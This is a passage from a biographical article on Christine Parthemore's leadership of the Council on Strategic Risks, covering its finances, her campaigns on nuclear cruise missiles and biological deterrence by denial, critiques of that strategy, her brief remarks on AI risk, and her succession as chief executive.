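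CSR's campaign against nuclear-armed cruise missiles had begun before then. A cruise missile flies like a small pilotless aircraft, staying low, and is hard to detect on radar. In 2015 Weber and William Perry, a former secretary of defense, publicly urged President Obama to cancel a new American one. They objected mainly that these missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and a country under attack, unable to tell which is coming, might assume it is nuclear and respond with nuclear weapons. The MacArthur grant was meant to strengthen the case among NATO countries for eliminating the missiles, to lower the risk of nuclear war and stop a new arms race.

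Supporters of the missiles answer that these weapons keep the bomber force useful. The B-52 is too old and visible to fly through modern air defenses, but it can launch cruise missiles from outside them. Without these missiles, the United States would have to rely on a smaller number of stealth bombers. Cruise missiles are also slow, which makes them a poor choice for a surprise attack meant to destroy another country's nuclear forces. Russia has its own, so if the United States gave them up alone, it would have less to trade in negotiations.

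Supporters also point out that American B-52s have fired conventional cruise missiles in several wars since 1991 without anyone mistaking them for nuclear ones. But the targets were countries, such as Iraq, that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Those wars provide little evidence about the danger Weber and Perry described, which would arise in a war with Russia or China.

A ban would deal with the danger only if each side could check that the other was complying. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union avoided part of this problem by banning all ground-launched missiles of certain ranges, whatever warhead they carried. A ban on only nuclear cruise missiles would leave thousands of conventional ones in service, and inspectors would need a way to show that none carried a nuclear warhead.

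## Chief executive of the Council on Strategic Risks, 2020–2025, and her work since

CSR made Parthemore its chief executive in January 2020. Femia and Werrell, who had shared the job, became directors of research. According to the Center for Climate & Security, Parthemore was still directing the Nolan Center and managing the climate and nuclear project.

### Growth, donors and the claim to be nonpartisan

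CSR was tiny when she took over. Its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Council On Strategic Risks*, show that it spent $593,159 in 2019 and reported no salaries except those of its officers and directors. Parthemore was already one of them. She received $16,500 as treasurer in 2018 and $39,865 as a director in 2019. By the end of 2023 CSR had 29 employees, according to Intellispect. Cause IQ, another directory of nonprofits, gives the same number for 2024, along with that year's finances. Amounts are in millions of dollars:

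| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 0.90 | 0.59 | +0.30 |
| 2020 | 2.32 | 1.20 | +1.12 |
| 2021 | 4.33 | 2.18 | +2.15 |
| 2022 | 4.95 | 3.32 | +1.63 |
| 2023 | 3.74 | 5.27 | −1.52 |
| 2024 | 6.47 | 5.42 | +1.05 |

CSR's revenue in 2024 was about seven times its 2019 level, but the growth was uneven. In 2023 contributions fell by a quarter while the wage bill rose by more than half, and CSR covered the gap with savings from earlier years. Parthemore's pay rose from $156,750 to $235,205 that year. Almost all of CSR's revenue came from contributions, so its budget depended on donors continuing to give.

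Most of those donors are hard to identify. Grantable's *The Council on Strategic Risks* lists 11 grantmakers that gave $2.4 million between 2020 and 2025, led by the V. Kann Rasmussen Foundation with $825,000, MacArthur with $600,000 and the Environmental Defense Fund with $440,000. CSR took in about $21.8 million from 2020 through 2024, so the list accounts for roughly a ninth of it. Cause IQ lists the Gates Foundation and a much larger source, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, at $6.7 million. Community foundations often distribute money on the advice of the individuals who gave it, so the original source of the $6.7 million is unclear.

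CSR describes itself as nonpartisan. InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, wrote that CSR's climate institute "professes to be nonpartisan" but took significant funding from the Mertz Gilmore Foundation, the Compton Foundation and the David Rockefeller Fund, all left-of-center grantmakers. It also pointed out that several of the institute's senior officials had served in Democratic administrations.

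The point about staff is stronger, and it applies to CSR as a whole. Parthemore and Weber worked in Obama's Pentagon, the board's chair, Sherri Goodman, worked in Clinton's, and Parthemore's successor came from Biden's State Department. Still, Parthemore criticized Biden's biodefense budget in his first year in office, and little in her case for better vaccines and disease detection is partisan. But the parties disagree about whether climate belongs in defense policy at all, so CSR can be on one side of that argument without endorsing candidates.

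### A wider program

Two weeks before the 2020 presidential election, CSR published proposals on biological, climate and nuclear threats for whoever won. The main one was a single White House strategy for all three. CSR also wanted to pair Pentagon and intelligence agency analysts with diplomats and development workers, who may notice trouble abroad earlier. In CSR's announcement, copied in Longterm Wiki's *The Council on Strategic Risks Offers Recommendations for the Next U.S. Administration*, Parthemore called the proposals "bold yet relatively simple".

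In April 2021, Biden's White House told the Pentagon to give priority to reducing biological threats with foreign partners. The Pentagon's first budget under Biden then cut its main program for that work by nearly 45 percent, as Parthemore and Weber (2021) complained that September in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*.

CSR's climate institute got a new director the same month. Femia and Werrell (2021), in *The Council on Strategic Risks Selects Erin Sikorsky as New Director*, announced that Sikorsky, the deputy director, would replace John Conger, a former Pentagon official. According to HSToday, the institute later hired staff to study ecological security, or how damage to species and ecosystems affects security. Parthemore had worked on much the same subject at CNAS a decade earlier, as one part of natural security.

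She also worked to train younger specialists. In November 2023 *Vox* named her to its Future Perfect 50, a yearly list of people working on large problems, for "training a generation to tackle a world of interlocking threats".

### Making biological weapons futile

Parthemore's main policy argument in these years was that the United States could make biological weapons not worth using. She and Weber had begun developing it before the pandemic. In August 2019, CSR and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, held a workshop on how to make such weapons obsolete, the first in a planned series. *A Summary of Workshop Discussions* (Singh, Parthemore and Weber, 2019) records what the participants said without naming the speakers.

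Two years later she and Weber developed the idea into a strategy of deterrence by denial. Deterrence usually relies on the threat of retaliation, which is weak against biological attacks because the victim may not know who attacked, or even that an attack took place. Deterrence by denial instead reduces what an attacker can expect to gain. If an outbreak would soon die out, an attacker has little reason to start one, whether or not the defender could identify them.

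The strategy starts with detection. Laboratories read the genetic code of whatever is making people ill, with help from machine learning, and track how it changes as it spreads. Sampling wastewater on ships, at bases and around large cities could reveal an infection before anyone has symptoms. Parthemore and Weber wrote that many parts of a global warning system already existed, and that the Pentagon's work with foreign laboratories had helped identify the first Covid-19 case outside China.

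Once scientists have the code, they can design a test. South Korea developed one for Covid-19 in two weeks. A military commander with a test can find out who is infected, give them any drug known to help, and keep units on base until more is known. Fewer people then fall ill while researchers work on a vaccine.

For vaccines, Parthemore and Weber put most of their hope in platforms, which are standard ways of making a vaccine in which only the part specific to the germ changes. With messenger RNA, manufacturers swap in a new genetic sequence and keep the rest of the process. One Covid-19 vaccine candidate was ready for clinical trials in just over a month, and discovery, testing and approval took about 11 months instead of the usual ten years or more.

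These measures can deter only people who know about them, so the last step is to demonstrate them. Parthemore and Weber wanted more exercises like Able Response, the series with South Korea, which they said was partly meant to make North Korea doubt that an attack would work. They also wanted the Pentagon to name deterrence as a purpose of its biodefense programs. They thought the strategy only required restoring the money that existing programs had lost, without adding significant new ones.

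Parthemore and Weber also objected to American policy leaving open the use of nuclear weapons to deter a very large biological attack. They called this risky and less likely to work than denial, and urged Biden to declare that nuclear weapons exist solely to deter and answer nuclear attacks. Biden had favored that position before, but the review his administration published in 2022 did not adopt it.

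### How well the argument holds up

Covid-19 is the best evidence both for and against the strategy. The science was as fast as Parthemore and Weber said. But about 300,000 Americans had died by December 2020, when the first people outside trials got a vaccine, and more than 650,000 by the time the article came out. Parthemore and Weber blamed politics and "imperfect implementation" and argued that the tools themselves had worked.

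That defense is weaker for deterrence than it would be for public health. A government considering an attack could look at what the United States did in 2020 and expect the same politics next time. Parthemore and Weber accepted that denial would be credible only if Americans and their leaders were united against biological threats, which is a demanding condition. Participants in the 2019 workshop had also warned that an attacker might spread false claims about vaccine safety. During the pandemic, Parthemore and Natasha Bajema wrote in Defense One that Washington should answer Chinese disinformation about the coronavirus "with science and truth", but true information did not persuade everyone to take a vaccine.

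The importance of speed also depends on the germ. Anthrax does not pass from person to person, but an attack on a large population could kill millions, and a new vaccine would come far too late for people who had already inhaled the spores. Parthemore and Weber proposed vaccinating widely beforehand and having antibiotics in place, with plans to distribute them quickly. For anthrax, they relied on fear of retaliation as well as denial to deter an attacker.

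The workshop participants had disagreed about the central claim. Some thought a plausible defense could be enough to deter an attack. Others answered that attackers may not reason carefully, or may use a biological weapon out of desperation whether or not it will cause mass casualties. The participants also disagreed about whether the United States must be able to prove who was responsible for an attack.

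Singh and colleagues also wrote that a terrorist would probably want to kill as many people as possible with fairly simple means, while a rival state might prefer a small attack that passes for a natural outbreak, or a slow one that damages the economy for years. A system built to stop mass deaths might still let such a state achieve most of its aims.

Engineered germs pose a harder problem, since defenses may lag behind them. *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, published by the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, argues that genetically engineered weapons would be nearly impossible to deter because they vary so much and are so hard to detect or trace. Deterrence by denial does not depend on tracing the attacker, so the difficulty of tracing does little to weaken it. The variety of the weapons and the difficulty of detecting them are more serious problems. If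 attackers can keep changing the germ, a stockpile of vaccines against known germs is of limited use.

Parthemore and Weber proposed preparing methods that work on many germs. A sequencing machine can read a genetic code nobody has seen before, protective equipment works against a wide range of agents, and work on a vaccine can start on an existing platform as soon as the code is known. This approach is good for detection but only a partial solution for vaccines, because scientists still have to find a target that produces immunity for the platform to deliver. Years of research on related coronaviruses had given them one for Covid-19, but in 2021, after four decades of work, there was still no vaccine for HIV.

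*Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, from the National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies, recommends combining denial with measures that constrain the threat itself, including intelligence agencies that can follow developments in the life sciences. Parthemore and Weber would mostly agree, since their strategy included keeping dangerous materials out of the wrong hands and making laboratories safer. The disagreement over how far defenses alone can be relied on will be difficult to settle, because states have seldom used biological weapons and a year without an attack does not show that the defenses deterred one.

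Faster tests and vaccines save lives in natural epidemics even if denial deters nobody, so spending on them is easier to justify than most spending on deterrence.

According to the Milken Institute, Parthemore also helped launch the Alliance to End Biological Threats, though most of her biographies don't mention it. Ending biological threats is a larger goal than the one she and Weber set in the 2021 article, which was to make mass-casualty attacks futile.

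The older phrase about making such weapons obsolete reappeared in 2025. That February, about 300 scientists, lawyers, officials and others met at Asilomar in California, 50 years after a famous meeting there on the safety of genetic engineering. Weber and the Stanford microbiologist David Relman chaired the discussions on pathogens and bioweapons. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, these discussions produced a statement titled "Condemning and Making Obsolete Biological Weapons".

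Parthemore told *Science* that a group like this "reaffirming that biology must not be weaponized for harm matters". Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky virus research, called this "another easy remark" in *Spineless. Again*, since hardly anyone defends building bioweapons. He wanted the meeting to confront experiments that make viruses more dangerous to people, but it reached no consensus on them. That is a fair criticism of the meeting, but it is a little hard on Parthemore, because states have signed the ban on biological weapons and then broken it, so repeating the rule has some use.

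### Nuclear weapons

In September 2024 Parthemore and Catherine Dill, CSR's chief operating officer, published "Paint the B-52s Brightly" in *War on the Rocks*, a website on defense policy. They called for reducing confusion between conventional and nuclear weapons, the same concern that motivated CSR's campaign against nuclear cruise missiles. Bright paint could help another country tell bombers apart on a runway or in a satellite image, but it would not show which warhead a missile in flight is carrying.

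In April 2025, *Defense News* published an article by Weber and Parthemore, "For nuclear deterrence, US policymakers must rely on facts, not hype". That year Parthemore also wrote a paper on the US nuclear science and technology base with two CSR colleagues, Andrew Facini and John Moulton. Its subject is close to her recommendation of a standing body to preserve the skills needed to eliminate WMD.

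### What she has said about AI

Parthemore has said little in public about artificial intelligence. Her fullest comments are from a late 2023 CNBC interview, reprinted in NBC Chicago's *The techno-optimists and doomsdayers inside Silicon Valley's most dangerous AI debate*. She was most worried about nuclear weapons. She said AI could cause "mass scale death" if governments used it to oversee these weapons, and that this risk needed immediate attention. In biology, she saw language models as useful laboratory assistants that could speed up medicine but could also help an attacker choose the most transmissible germ.

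She called AI "dual-use tech at its purest," said there was no case in which it was more of a weapon than a solution, and did not want to slow it down. But she wanted a person to keep the final say, as the Pentagon had promised for its own systems. "The AI itself cannot be the authority," she said, because people understood the tools so poorly that they were likely to trust them too much.

Her rule about authority fits the nuclear danger well, since it would keep a machine from making the decision. It wouldn't stop a person from asking a model for help with a pathogen, because the danger in that case comes from the human already in charge. For that threat, she has to rely on AI helping defenders at least as much as it helps attackers.

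That is plausible for detection and vaccine design. But most of the time spent on the Covid-19 vaccines went to testing and approval. AI would have to shorten those stages too, or it would mainly speed up the part that was already fast. She may have a good answer, but she does not give one in the interview.

Parthemore's later appearances add little about her views on AI. Participants at the 2025 Asilomar meeting discussed AI but reached no consensus on it, and her remark to *Science* was about bioweapons. In spring 2026 she was due to speak on an online panel about AI and biological risk with Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Matthew Hepburn, who had worked on the government's Covid-19 vaccine program. Catalyze's *Frontiers in Biosecurity* announced that they would discuss gaps in policy and where donors' money could do the most good, but did not indicate Parthemore's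 own views.

In August 2026 two specialists, Arnold and Mauroni (2026), wrote in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that discussion of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had become "so fantastical as to be unserious". They argued that scenarios of AI-enabled bioweapons filled the headlines while Russia was using the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine. They blamed outsiders whose speculation had crowded out people with technical experience, and a government that had closed the committees and conferences where such people used to meet.

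Arnold and Mauroni do not name Parthemore, and their case fits her only in part. Her 2023 comments about AI and mass death are the kind of talk they object to. But she had worked on these weapons inside the Pentagon, and most of her biodefense proposals would be useful in an ordinary epidemic. She would probably share their regret about lost expertise.

Arnold and Mauroni cite the response in Syria as ad hoc, dealing with weapons that American leaders had neglected. Weber and Parthemore saw it as a success of preparation. That is fair for the equipment, but the choice of a ship was improvised.

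### The succession

CSR announced on December 8, 2025, that Mallory Stewart would become chief executive, according to Longterm Wiki. She took over on January 1, 2026, ending Parthemore's six years in the job. Stewart was already CSR's executive vice president, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Mallory Stewart*. Stewart, who trained as a lawyer, had been Biden's senior director for arms control at the National Security Council and then an assistant secretary of state until January 2025. UNIDIR's *Mallory Stewart* lists her as CSR's chief executive, as does the Foreign Policy Association's *America's Strategic Risks*, for a talk on September 30, 2026.

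Parthemore's biographies on the websites of the Milken Institute, *Lawfare* and the Global Governance Forum still list her as CSR's chief executive. Catalyze's notice for the spring 2026 panel correctly describes her as CSR's former chief executive, now running the Nolan Center.
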